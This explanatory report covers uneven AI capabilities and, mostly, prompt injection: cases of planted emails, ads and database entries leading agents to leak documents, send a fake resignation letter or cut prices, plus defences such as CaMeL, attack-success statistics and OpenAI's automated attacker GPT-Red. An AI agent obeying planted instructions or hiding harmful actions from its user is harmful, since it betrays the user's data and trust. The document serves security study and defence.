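# Whether Persistent Specific Weaknesses in AI Systems Limit Progress Toward General Capability

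## What does it mean for a capable AI system to have a persistent weakness?

AI systems have a persistent weakness when they still fail at something after developers have learned of the failure, worked on it and released several newer generations. Researchers disagree about how much such weaknesses matter. Some expect ordinary progress to remove them one by one, while others suspect they come from something basic in how current systems learn. The disagreement is hard to settle because the newest systems do things no person had managed before, yet still fail at tasks most people find trivial.

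Two examples from November 2026 show that AI models can help solve a very hard problem and still fail at a simple one. On the 20th, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture that bears on how the prime numbers are distributed. Williams reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) that Alpöge found the proof by working with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities, who maintain the language and its mathematics library, certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). That same month, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues published a test in *Humanity's First Exam*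 (2026) that includes a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. The answer is four, but several models from different companies got it wrong.

The conditions for the two tasks were unequal. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that Alpöge put in months of repeated, closely guided work with Claude, and the proof checkers would have rejected any false step. A model counting the mugs had one picture, no tools and nobody to catch a mistake. Still, nobody would expect a person who could help prove the Riemann hypothesis to miscount mugs, even without help.

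### Models, agents and benchmarks

A model is usually a neural network, a program whose behaviour comes from a very large set of adjustable numbers rather than rules written by a programmer. Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in vast quantities of text, as the Yale Review essay *Jagged Intelligence* explains. They then train it further to hold a conversation, write code or work through a hard problem. The public uses systems, which combine one or more models with other software. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of GPT-5, a model, and ChatGPT, a system that adds a chat window, content processing and web access. An agent is a model that uses tools, such as a browser, and takes actions over several steps.

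The same flaw in a model can have no effect in one system and serious effects in another. A model that miscounts objects in an image may do better once it has a tool for enlarging parts of the image. A model that strangers can easily mislead does limited harm in a chat window and much more when it can send email.

Researchers compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with known answers. One well-known benchmark has more than eight thousand arithmetic word problems for schoolchildren. A benchmark score is an average over whatever its makers chose to include, so a high score is weak evidence about anything outside it. General capability, meaning competence across a wide range of tasks, is much harder to measure. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) describes generality as a floor, a measurable baseline beneath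 a model's peaks of ability. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches people across a broad range of cognitive tasks, though definitions differ in how they treat weak spots.

### Three kinds of weakness

A capability gap is something a system cannot do, or does much worse than people, even when nobody interferes. Counting overlapping objects, such as keys bunched on a ring, may be one example. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a visual perception test with 2,876 questions, gave eight models three tries each at every question. Every try by every model failed on 61.8% of the counting questions. The test later added OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which came first outright on 11 of the 21 abilities tested but trailed another model, Qwen-3.8-Max, at perceiving colour.

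A system is unreliable when it sometimes fails at a task it can do. For example, an assistant might copy the total from a receipt correctly nine times and misread it the tenth. Kelly and colleagues designed their exam to expose such failures. They wrote each easy task in four closely related versions and gave every version to each model six times. The leading models solved essentially every group of four at least once. The probability of getting sixteen right answers in a row, four on each version, averaged 92.4% across all the groups for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 73.7% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2.

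A vulnerability is a failure that an adversary can cause on purpose, though it may be rare in ordinary use. Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarise her inbox, and a stranger has sent her an email with an instruction for the assistant. If the assistant follows it, that is prompt injection, the best-documented vulnerability of current systems.

Each kind of weakness calls for different evidence. Repeating a question helps distinguish a gap from unreliability, since a model that fails six times out of six probably cannot do it, while one that fails only twice probably can. Kelly and colleagues made this comparison and found that roughly half of the models' shortfall came from questions the models failed every time and half from questions they failed only sometimes. A symptom such as miscounting objects may therefore reflect either a gap or unreliability. Repetition is nearly useless for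 detecting a vulnerability, because attackers choose their inputs rather than drawing them at random. An assistant may handle a million ordinary emails without an error and still fail on the one that an attacker wrote after studying the assistant.

The line between an ordinary weakness and a vulnerability to attack is not always clear. In work described by The Yale Review, researchers at Apple added irrelevant details to simple word problems, such as a remark in a problem about picking kiwis that five of the fruit were smaller than average. All the models they tested did substantially worse. The researchers were not attacking the models, and the added details would not trouble most people, but an adversary could add such details deliberately.

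### What makes a weakness persistent

A weakness counts as persistent only if developers know about it, have tried to remove it, and still find it several model generations later. A failure that nobody has noticed may disappear as soon as someone notices it. If developers knew about a failure but didn't think it was worth fixing, its survival doesn't show whether they could have fixed it. A failure that survives a single release may have been discovered too late to address in that round of training.

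Many apparent limits have not lasted. By August 2026, Claude had attempted the Riemann hypothesis and failed, though it had improved a long-standing bound in a related problem, according to Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026). The proof came three months later. In February, Bengio and colleagues had listed mathematics requiring novel insight among the things most experts agreed AI could not do. Morris and colleagues recall that GPT-3, a language model from 2020, was unreliable at simple arithmetic. In *How 'jagged intelligence' can reframe the AI debate*, Metz (2026) reported that many weaknesses people had pointed out in 2024 and early 2025 were gone by April 2026, and the economist Alex Imas told him that the valleys in the technology were closing.

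Whether a weakness has lasted also depends on how broadly one describes it. A failure on one particular picture hardly ever lasts, while the tendency to make some mistakes will probably never go away. Kelly and colleagues' exam included only questions that at least one model of mid-2026 had got wrong, and by November GPT-6.2 Astra was answering 97.8% of them correctly on a single try. Yet counting objects in an image, which Bengio and colleagues had named as a weak point in February, still accounted for 23% of all wrong answers across the 18 models in the exam. (How hard developers have worked on counting is not public, so it may not meet the condition that they tried to remove the weakness.) It makes sense to describe a weakness by naming an ability, such as counting or resisting hidden instructions, and giving its failure rate. A drop from one in five to one in fifty is a large improvement,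 but the rate may still be too high for the job.

### Where the idea of jaggedness comes from

Researchers noticed uneven ability in machines long before language models existed. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that basic perception, which people manage without effort, took far more computation than high-level reasoning. This became known as Moravec's paradox, and something like it still holds. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), a test of intuitive visual reasoning, sorted 8,573 failures by 24 models by cause. Visual perception accounted for 53%, inference about things the picture leaves implicit for 41%, and abstract reasoning for 5%. These figures suggest that the models seldom went wrong in the logic once they had the facts of the scene right. They cannot show that perception is the main weakness of AI in general, because a test made of pictures will mostly collect errors about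 pictures.

The term "jagged" dates from 2023, when Dell'Acqua and colleagues studied knowledge workers who used AI and described a "jagged frontier" between the tasks it could do and the tasks it could not. As Morris and colleagues summarise the finding, this frontier did not follow how difficult people thought the tasks were, which makes it harder for workers to judge what they can safely delegate. A year later Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding researchers, coined "jagged intelligence". In remarks quoted by Metz, he observed that many kinds of knowledge and skill improve together in people from birth to adulthood, but need not do so in AI models. By February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report* was also calling current capabilities "jagged". Bengio and colleagues contrast AI's strength in code generation and expert-level science questions with its weakness in counting objects,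 reasoning about physical space and recovering from basic errors in long tasks.

Jaggedness is unevenness compared with the human pattern of abilities, and Morris and colleagues call the concept "inherently anthropocentric". People's abilities are uneven too, but a model with the same strengths and weaknesses as people would count as smooth on the measure that Morris and colleagues propose.

People's weak areas are easy to find once somebody looks for them. Kelly and colleagues gave the candidate questions for their exam to people as well, and people did worst on the mathematical ones (76% correct) and best on the visual ones (84%). The order of the categories was reversed for the models, which scored from 98% on mathematics down to 83% on vision. The two groups answered different sets of questions, so only the order is comparable. On one question about an event that never happened, three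 of the four people named a real treaty. People also scored unevenly on *FlowBench* (2026), a test of spatial judgement. They correctly answered 87.2% of questions about relative position, such as which object is closer, but only 71.3% of questions about whether objects count as near. GPT-6 Astra scored 94.2% and 85.6% on the same two types, again on a somewhat different selection of questions.

The problem with AI's uneven abilities is less the unevenness itself than its unfamiliar pattern. People judge one another's competence by extrapolating from one skill to related ones, but this extrapolation often fails with AI models.

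### Three claims about limits

People who argue that a persistent weakness limits AI progress may mean that it slows improvement in the system's other abilities, that it prevents people from using the system safely or profitably, or that a system with such a weakness should not be called general. Evidence for one of these claims is often not evidence for the others.

Unreliability did not stop Claude from contributing to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, so the claim that it limits progress looks weak, at least in mathematics. It can still limit use. Bengio and colleagues write that unreliability makes AI difficult to adopt safely in medicine and finance, where errors can have grave consequences and people still have to verify a system's output. Much of the difference comes from how hard that output is to check. Lean automatically rejects false steps in a proof, so a mathematician can work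 with a model that is often wrong, but a doctor has no such program for checking a doubtful diagnosis.

A persistent weakness can show that an AI system lacks general intelligence without showing that the system isn't useful. Pocket calculators have beaten people at arithmetic for decades, and accountants bought them even though nobody thinks they have general intelligence. François Chollet, a researcher who designs tests of general intelligence for AI, told Metz in April 2026 that AI has "a lot of different skills" but no general intelligence. Someone who agrees with him could still pay for a coding assistant.

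A weakness can make a system unfit for a task without showing that it lacks general capability. If a bank clerk fell for every phone scam, the bank would be right to stop him from approving transfers, but it would be odd to conclude that he lacks general intelligence. The same may be true of an AI agent that is vulnerable to prompt injection.

The claim about progress can also be true on its own. Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder of OpenAI, has argued that current models "generalize dramatically worse than people", as quoted in The Yale Review. If he is right, developers must train a model separately for skills that a person would pick up from related ones. That training works best where answers are clearly right or wrong, as Metz notes of mathematics and programming. Progress would then be slow in fields such as creative writing or philosophy, where answers can't be graded as clearly, but coding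 products would remain as useful as before.

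## Why is prompt injection hard to eliminate?

A language model receives the instructions it should follow and the material it should only read in the same form, and it relies on its training to tell them apart. Developers therefore can't fix prompt injection by correcting a faulty piece of code, as they can with most software flaws. They can train the model to resist planted instructions, which makes attacks less likely to succeed but doesn't guarantee that they fail. They can also limit what the surrounding system lets those instructions do. Such limits can rule out many harmful actions, but they also stop the assistant from finishing some tasks the user wanted.

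### How an email turns into a command

When the user asks her assistant to summarise her inbox, the software around the model joins the developer's standing instructions, her request and the emails, in that order, into one text. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) writes this as F(p‖d), where the model F runs on a prompt p with the data d appended. The software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and converts each token into a list of numbers called its embedding. The word "send" gets the same embedding whether the user or a stranger wrote it.

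The model then predicts a likely next token, adds it to the text and repeats. Some of its output is a reply to the user, and some consists of commands to tools, such as a command to open or send a message. The software carries out these commands.

Now suppose that the stranger's email asks the assistant to forward the user's tax documents to an outside address. No fixed rule stops the model from following that request. From many training examples, the model learned a tendency to follow text in some positions and formats and not in others. If the email looks enough like the text it learned to follow, the model may write a command to send the documents, and the software will send them with the user's own permissions.

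Developers also put markers around outside content to show where it begins and ends. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026) argue in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* that these markers are weak barriers. A token's position doesn't show who wrote it, and an attacker can type imitation markers into an email. Carefully written software can remove the imitations, but the model still depends entirely on its training to interpret the genuine markers.

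Training the model to ignore every request it finds in an email wouldn't work, because users sometimes want it to act on one. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser et al., 2025) gives the example of a user who tells the assistant to answer an email with whatever information the sender is requesting. The assistant then has to follow a stranger's request, within limits the user never stated.

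### Injection and jailbreaking

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes direct injections, where the user types the hostile instructions, from indirect ones, where the instructions arrive in a webpage, email or document that the model reads during a task. The email above is an indirect injection. Jailbreaking means getting a model to break its developer's content rules, for example by explaining how to build a bomb, and the attacker is usually the person typing.

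In an indirect injection the user is the victim, and the planted request may be ordinary. Forwarding documents is part of an email assistant's job and is wrong here only because the wrong person asked, so teaching a model to recognise dangerous topics does little to help. Many writers use "prompt injection" and "jailbreaking" loosely. *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks*, a January 2026 essay on Schneier on Security by the security expert Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan, counts tricking a chatbot into revealing weapon-making instructions as prompt injection. The distinction matters because a proof about jailbreaking may not apply to planted emails.

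### Why the cure for SQL injection does not carry over

The programmer Simon Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, an old attack on databases, because he saw the same mistake in both. As Willison (2025) explains in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, the mistake is that a program joins trusted and untrusted text together. SQL is the language programs use to send commands to a database. A carelessly written website might look up a customer by pasting whatever name the visitor types into such a command. A visitor who types SQL instead of a name can then change what the command does.

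Programmers largely fixed SQL injection with parameterised queries. The website sends the database a command with a blank in it and sends the name separately. The database interprets the command without looking at the name, so it treats anything in the blank as just a name, however strange.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned in December 2025 against expecting a cure for prompt injection like the one for SQL injection. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, its technical director for platforms research, argues that a database handles commands and data differently, while a language model only predicts the next token and so has no separate place for data such as an email. He thinks prompt injection may never be fully mitigated, and calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a program that others can trick into misusing its powers.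 He advises assuming that an attacker could gain control of any tool the model can use, and leaving AI out of systems that can't tolerate the remaining risk.

Prompt injection has the same cause as SQL injection, but the same fix won't work. A parameterised query ensures that a database treats a customer's name only as data, never as part of a command. Nobody can give an assistant the same protection from the text of an email, because it has to interpret that text to summarise it.

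Two weeks later OpenAI reached a similar view about Atlas, its web browser with a built-in agent. The company had trained an AI model to attack the agent, and one attack it found was an email planted in a user's inbox. When the user asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email and sent the user's chief executive a resignation letter instead. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) compares prompt injection to online scams and calls it "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", though the company expects to keep reducing the risk. Some outside experts doubted that finding and patching attacks would be enough. Nolan's *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas* (2025) quotes security researcher Charlie Eriksen, who said that such work catches obvious failures but doesn't "change the underlying dynamic".

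### Has anyone proved that prevention is impossible?

That July, Schneier (2026) went further than OpenAI's forecast in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*: "We know that preventing prompt injection is impossible in the general case." A reader objected that the paper behind this claim was about jailbreaks, and that a different architecture might keep trusted and untrusted text apart.

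The paper was probably by Apostol Vassilev of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which had publicised his proof in June. In *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, Vassilev (2025) builds on Gödel's discovery that no finite set of rules can prove every mathematical truth. He considers a policy that forbids an infinite set of prompts, and a checker that verifies proofs of statements about those prompts. For any number n, there are finitely many programs of n bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt, so infinitely many forbidden prompts are too complex for any program that short to output.

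If the checker could confirm this about some prompt, a search program could run through all the prompts and proofs until it found a prompt that the checker confirmed, and output that prompt. The search program takes a fixed number of bits plus about log₂ n more to state n, so for large n it is shorter than n bits. It would then output a prompt that no program that short can output, which is a contradiction. There are therefore true statements about forbidden prompts that the checker can never confirm.

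Vassilev concludes that some adversarial prompts will get past any policy, and NIST summarises the result as showing that no finite set of guardrails is "universally robust". This doesn't seem to follow, because the unprovable statements are about how long a program must be to output a given prompt, and a filter can block the prompt without that information. A filter that blocked everything would stop every attack, so a convincing impossibility proof would also have to specify how useful the system must remain. Schneier's reader was also right about the scope, because Vassilev analyses only attacks through the main prompt.

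Pant and colleagues deal with prompt injection itself. They ask how well anyone could tell, from a model's internal representation of a piece of text, whether the text came from a trusted source. If trusted and untrusted text are equally common, the lowest possible error rate is

P = ½ (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, is 0 when the two kinds of representation are distributed identically and 1 when they never overlap. With a TV of 0.98, even a perfect classifier would be wrong 1% of the time. Pant and colleagues add that untrusted text has to influence the model's decisions, since a model that couldn't take in the email would be useless. They also note that an attacker can reword a request in endless ways, while training covers a finite number of them. They conclude that no defence that works only inside such a model can guarantee perfect prevention.

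This argument is more relevant than Vassilev's, but it too proves less than "impossible" suggests. Pant and colleagues assume the overlap in the model's deeper layers and support that assumption with measurements on one small model. Even if training can't guarantee the right response to every wording, a successful attack may not always exist. The property they prove unattainable is making the same decisions about tools and refusals whenever two inputs have the same meaning. This differs from resistance to injection, because a model that obeyed every planted request, however worded, would have that property.

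Pant and colleagues exempt several kinds of design from their theorem, including models that process trusted and untrusted text separately and systems in which an outside program decides which tools may run. They also exempt ASIDE, a method that gives instructions and data different embeddings. An attacker can't forge that difference, but the model presumably still has to learn from examples how to respond to it.

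The reader's second objection therefore also holds, and Schneier's claim goes further than either proof. He and Raghavan had been more cautious in one passage of their January essay, writing that nobody knows whether a model that takes in commands and outside content through one channel could be immune. The distinction may not matter much to someone deciding whether to give an assistant access to her bank account, because nobody can currently guarantee that such a model will resist every attack.

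### Training the model or restricting the system

Most defences try to make the model, or a filter in front of it, better at recognising planted instructions. Developers train models on examples of attacks, label outside content as data, or repeat the user's request after it. Anthropic pairs its browser agent with classifiers, which are models trained to detect hostile commands hidden in text or images. These measures have made some models much harder to attack, but they all depend on learned judgement. OpenAI has written that filters placed between an agent and the outside world don't usually catch fully developed attacks. Willison objects that a detector catching 99% of attacks still fails as security, because attackers will look for the other 1%.

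The alternative is to accept that the model may be fooled and build the system so that this does little harm. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues set a strict rule that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger any harmful action. A simple design lets the model choose from a short list of approved actions and never shows it the results. This is safe, but the assistant could no longer summarise anything.

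CaMeL, a system that researchers at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, allows much more. It divides the work between two models. The planning model receives the user's request but none of the emails. For the inbox summary, it would write a short program that fetches the unread emails, passes them to the reading model and displays the result. The reading model receives the emails but has no tools. It may treat the request to forward the tax documents as an instruction, but the program has no step that sends anything, and the reading model can't add one.

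Some tasks do require the assistant to send something. If the user asks it to find Bob's address in her last email and send him a reminder, an attacker could plant a false address for the reading model to find. CaMeL therefore records where each piece of data came from. A security rule can then allow messages to addresses the user already trusts and require her approval for any others. Willison worries that people who see too many of these requests will start approving everything.

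### What the guarantee covers

CaMeL guarantees that untrusted text can't add actions to the plan, but information taken from that text can still be false. For example, an attacker's email could make the reading model report that tomorrow's meeting is cancelled when it isn't.

Untrusted text can also influence which of the planned actions the system takes. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) applied the design to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. Plans for these agents need many branches, such as one for closing a cookie notice if it appears. The researchers built an advertisement that looked like a cookie notice, and the agent clicked it and went to the attacker's site without leaving its plan.

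The guarantee can also fail when several protected agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues planted an instruction in a database of job applicants, then asked three CaMeL agents to send a summary of the applicants to a coworker. The coordinating agent pasted the summary into its request to the messaging agent. The messaging agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, so it followed the planted instruction and emailed the applicants' details to an outsider. After the researchers changed the system to pass data between agents separately from instructions, none of the attacks in their benchmark succeeded.

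CaMeL's record of where data came from has gaps too. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) describe a program that leaks a secret by skipping a step, which CaMeL misses because it tracks only the steps that run. They built an alternative and checked its security theorems in Lean. It resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks.

### What it costs

CaMeL's planning model must write its program before seeing any data, so it can't revise its plan if the data contains something unexpected. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes CaMeL's task performance as comparable to an unprotected agent's, but later tests found larger losses. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL with five models on a benchmark of professional tasks that several agents complete together. CaMeL lowered the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two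 strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5.

In another test, described in *SecureClaw* (2026), CaMeL blocked all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, while SecureClaw, a rival design, completed 59. SecureClaw's developers ran the test and had to adapt CaMeL to their setup, so the result may understate what CaMeL can do. For agents that operate a computer, Foerster and colleagues' approach kept at most 57% of leading models' performance.

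Many of these tests also left out the rules about where data may go. When Garby and colleagues turned on CaMeL's rules for a set of banking tasks, CaMeL completed half as many as it had without them. Their own system, with its checks always on, did about as well as CaMeL with its rules off. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) reports another design that performs comparably to CaMeL without separate planning and reading models. In that design's one recorded failure, which barely counts as an attack, the agent booked the right hotel but quoted a review that recommended a different one.

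Some of this loss should shrink as models get better at planning, which would fit the fact that the two strongest models lost less. But a planner that can't read an email can't follow steps that appear only in that email. If the user wants her assistant to follow the setup instructions her IT department emailed, either she has to vouch for the email or a model has to judge whether it is genuine.

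### Where the weakness lies

The weakness starts in the architecture, because current language models take in commands and content as one stream and have no built-in way to separate them. How often attacks succeed also depends on the individual model and its training. In Peters-Gill and colleagues' tests without CaMeL, the same set of attacks worked 36.1% of the time against GPT-4.1 and never against GPT-5.5, although a more determined attacker might still have succeeded.

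The harm an attack can do, like the harm from other model flaws, depends on the system around the model. With CaMeL, attacks succeeded only 0.5% of the time even against GPT-4.1. Developers can therefore protect users from a vulnerable model when the steps of a task can be fixed in advance. When a task requires following instructions in outside text, the system must again rely on the model's judgement or let the user decide.

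## Has resistance to prompt injection improved as models became more capable?

Newer models resist prompt injection much better than those of early 2025, mainly because developers trained them to and less because they became more capable in general. The gains are largest against attacks that people have already collected. In a demanding test from September 2026, an attacker that had practised on 40 coding tasks and could try each one 200 times still hijacked every system in at least 35 of them.

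### What two competitions found

In spring 2025 the security company Gray Swan offered the public prize money for attacking AI agents. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get agents to break their own rules, for example by disclosing another patient's medical records. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports more than 62,000 successes. Attackers got each of the 22 models to perform every behaviour they targeted. Instructions hidden in outside content worked 27.1% of the time, compared with 5.7% for instructions attackers typed directly to the agent.

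More capable models were not reliably better at resisting prompt injection. GPT-4.5 was about ten times the size of GPT-4o and scored higher on capability tests, but Zou and colleagues found no matching difference in how well it resisted attacks. Two of OpenAI's smaller models, o3-mini and o4-mini, were about equally capable, yet one was much easier to attack than the other. Reasoning for longer helped Claude 3.7 Sonnet slightly and o3-mini hardly at all.

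Gray Swan's next competition, the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, covered only instructions planted in outside content. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent did something harmful and didn't mention it to the user. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, report that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. Success rates ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. These rates are much lower than the 27.1% from the earlier competition, but the scenarios were different and success usually required concealment, so the difference doesn't measure a trend.

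The attackers could read the whole conversation before writing their attack and knew exactly which action they had to trigger, advantages that a stranger sending an email would rarely have. Still, attacks succeeded against even Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios.

### Why 13 models can't settle the question

Dziemian and colleagues compared each model's attack success rate with its score on GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult science questions. The correlation was −0.31, where −1 would mean that success rates fell in a perfectly straight line as scores rose and 0 would mean no straight-line relation. The p-value was 0.3, so if capability and resistance were unrelated, chance would produce a correlation at least this strong about 30% of the time.

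This is weak evidence that capability helps, but it doesn't show that capability makes no difference. With 13 models, a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.74 to 0.29, so the true relation could be strongly protective or mildly harmful. That interval is probably too narrow, because it treats the models as independent. Three were Claude models, two came from OpenAI and two from Amazon, and models from one developer tend to share training methods.

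Within the Claude family, the more capable models were harder to attack. From most to least capable, attacks succeeded 0.5% of the time against Opus 4.5, 1.0% against Sonnet 4.5 and 1.3% against Haiku 4.5. Amazon's two models followed the same pattern. This may reflect the effect of capability when training is roughly constant, though a developer may also put more safety work into its best model. Comparisons between developers suggest that training matters more than capability. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, both scored around 85% on GPQA Diamond, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi.

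Within the Claude family, more capable models didn't stay more resistant either. In July 2026 Anthropic published a test of agents that operate a web browser. Without extra safeguards, attacks succeeded 29.7% of the time against Claude Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's most capable models, and 0.93% of the time against the less capable Sonnet 5.

### What fell during 2026

With each major model, developers publish a system card, a document that reports tests of the model's abilities and safety. These cards now often include attack success rates. The tests change from card to card, so a lower rate is evidence of better resistance only if it comes from the same test as the earlier rate.

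Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, resisted prompt injection much better in some settings than in others. According to VentureBeat, none of 200 attempts succeeded in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. The chance of at least one success within 200 attempts was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

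Claude Mythos Preview followed in April. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a set of notes on its system card, reports that single attack attempts succeeded 0.1% of the time on a benchmark that Gray Swan built from the 2025 competition. The rate for Opus 4.6 on the same benchmark was roughly 18%. Mythos Preview was also a large step up in capability, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) calls it the company's most capable model to date, so this comparison can't separate the effect of capability from the effect of training. Anthropic soon stopped reporting the benchmark because its models had nearly saturated it.

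Its replacement used newer attacks. For the first version, Gray Swan chose 1,130 attacks across 28 scenarios, favouring attacks that had worked on several models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, gives these results:

| Model | One attempt | Within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% |

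An attacker was more likely to succeed with one attempt against GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable version of GPT-5.6, than with 15 attempts against Opus 5. Attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 20.8% of the time against GPT-5.5, OpenAI's previous model, so Sol had barely improved on this test.

By September, Gray Swan had extended the benchmark to 1,804 attacks and 37 scenarios, and Anthropic had changed the setup by leaving on classifiers that can pass a request to an older model. The success rate of attacks on Opus 5 within 15 attempts was 4.8%, more than twice the July figure, although the model was the same. Because the benchmark and setup had changed, the two figures are not directly comparable.

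On the extended version, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports an attack success rate of 0.1% for one attempt and 1.0% within 15 attempts. The best model from another developer, Gemini 3.7 Flash, had a rate of 9.2% within 15 attempts, and most others were between 24% and 53%. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes GPT-6 Astra, released two days after Fable 5.1, as "significantly more robust to prompt injections than GPT‑5.6 Sol" but gives no rates. Both companies have since released newer models.

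### What repeated attempts do to a low rate

Attackers can usually try more than once. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, then all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The probability of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^k

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, it reported that a single attempt succeeded 4.7% of the time on a Gray Swan benchmark of strong attacks. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would be 38% in ten attempts and 99% in a hundred. The reported figures were 33.6% and 63%.

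The formula gives too high a figure because it treats every scenario as equally hard. Suppose each attempt had a 7.5% chance of success in 63% of the scenarios, and none of the benchmark's attacks ever worked in the other 37%. The average success rate for one attempt would still be about 4.7% (0.63 × 7.5%). After ten attempts, at least one attack would have succeeded in 54% of the vulnerable scenarios, or 34% of all scenarios. After a hundred, at least one would have succeeded in nearly all the vulnerable scenarios, but in none of the others.

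| Attempts | Equal difficulty | Two kinds of scenario | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 38% | 34% | 33.6% |
| 100 | 99% | 63% | 63% |

The real scenarios must vary more than this, and other mixtures would also fit. But the close match suggests that the 4.7% averages some tasks where the model was quite vulnerable with others where it withstood everything in the collection.

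The July results for Opus 5 were a more extreme example. Gray Swan's automated attacker made 200 attempts in each of 14 scenarios in which the model operated a computer, and 15 of the 2,800 attempts (0.54%) succeeded. All 15 successes came from a single scenario, whereas about nine scenarios should have had at least one if all had been equally hard. Uneven difficulty probably also explains why attacks on Opus 4.6 succeeded in only 78.6% of scenarios (11 of 14). If all the scenarios had been equally hard, its rate of 17.8% per attempt would have made success within 200 attempts practically certain in each.

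An average is therefore a poor guide to an individual user's risk. Her risk is lower than the average suggests if her assistant only does tasks on which it resists injection well, and much higher if it does one of the weak tasks.

Attempts also aren't independent because an attack that has worked once is likely to work again. When Dziemian and colleagues reran attacks that had broken Claude and GPT models against those same models, at least half succeeded. An attacker could use a thousand attempts to find a wording that works, then send it to thousands of people whose assistants are set up in the same way. Most emails of this kind would compromise no inboxes and a rare one might compromise many, so Anthropic's 0.1% for Fable 5.1 shouldn't be read as one compromised inbox in every thousand.

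### How OpenAI trained an attacker

A model trained on a fixed list of attacks may learn to recognise only those attacks. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) address this in *GPT-Red* by training a second model to keep inventing new ones. They used reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat behaviour that earned a reward. OpenAI used about as much computing power to train the attacker, GPT-Red, as it did for the same stage of training its recent production models.

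Each round starts with an ordinary task, such as searching a user's email, and a place where an outsider could plausibly write something, such as the body of one message. GPT-Red receives a goal, for example getting the agent to send private data to an outside address. It drafts an attack, tries it on the defending model and revises it based on the result. When it submits a final version, automatic checks reject the attack if it changed anything a real outsider couldn't reach. Otherwise the defender carries out the task with the attack in place. GPT-Red earns a reward if the attack works. The defender earns one if it ignores the attack and finishes the user's task, so it can't earn the reward by refusing to do anything. Both models then update before the next round.

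In early experiments with only one defender, the attacker often converged on a narrow set of attacks, so the researchers trained GPT-Red against many defenders with different weaknesses. Simple attacks appeared early in training and more elaborate ones later, including text that imitates the defender's reasoning so that the defender treats the attacker's plan as its own.

GPT-Red outperformed human attackers on the scenarios from Gray Swan's competition. In OpenAI's copy of the Arena, it found a working attack on GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for humans, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026). After practising on a simulation, it also got an AI agent running a real vending machine in OpenAI's office to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and cancel another customer's order. Wallace and colleagues caution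 that people may still find kinds of attack that GPT-Red would never consider.

OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. Attacks that imitate the model's reasoning failed 5.2% of the time against GPT-5.1 and 95.9% of the time against GPT-5.6. When GPT-Red attacked GPT-5.6 in scenarios from the Arena, fewer than 4% of its attempts succeeded. The researchers also replayed human attacks from the 2025 competition against GPT-5.6. The automatic grader marked only one as a success, and the researchers judged that to be a grading error.

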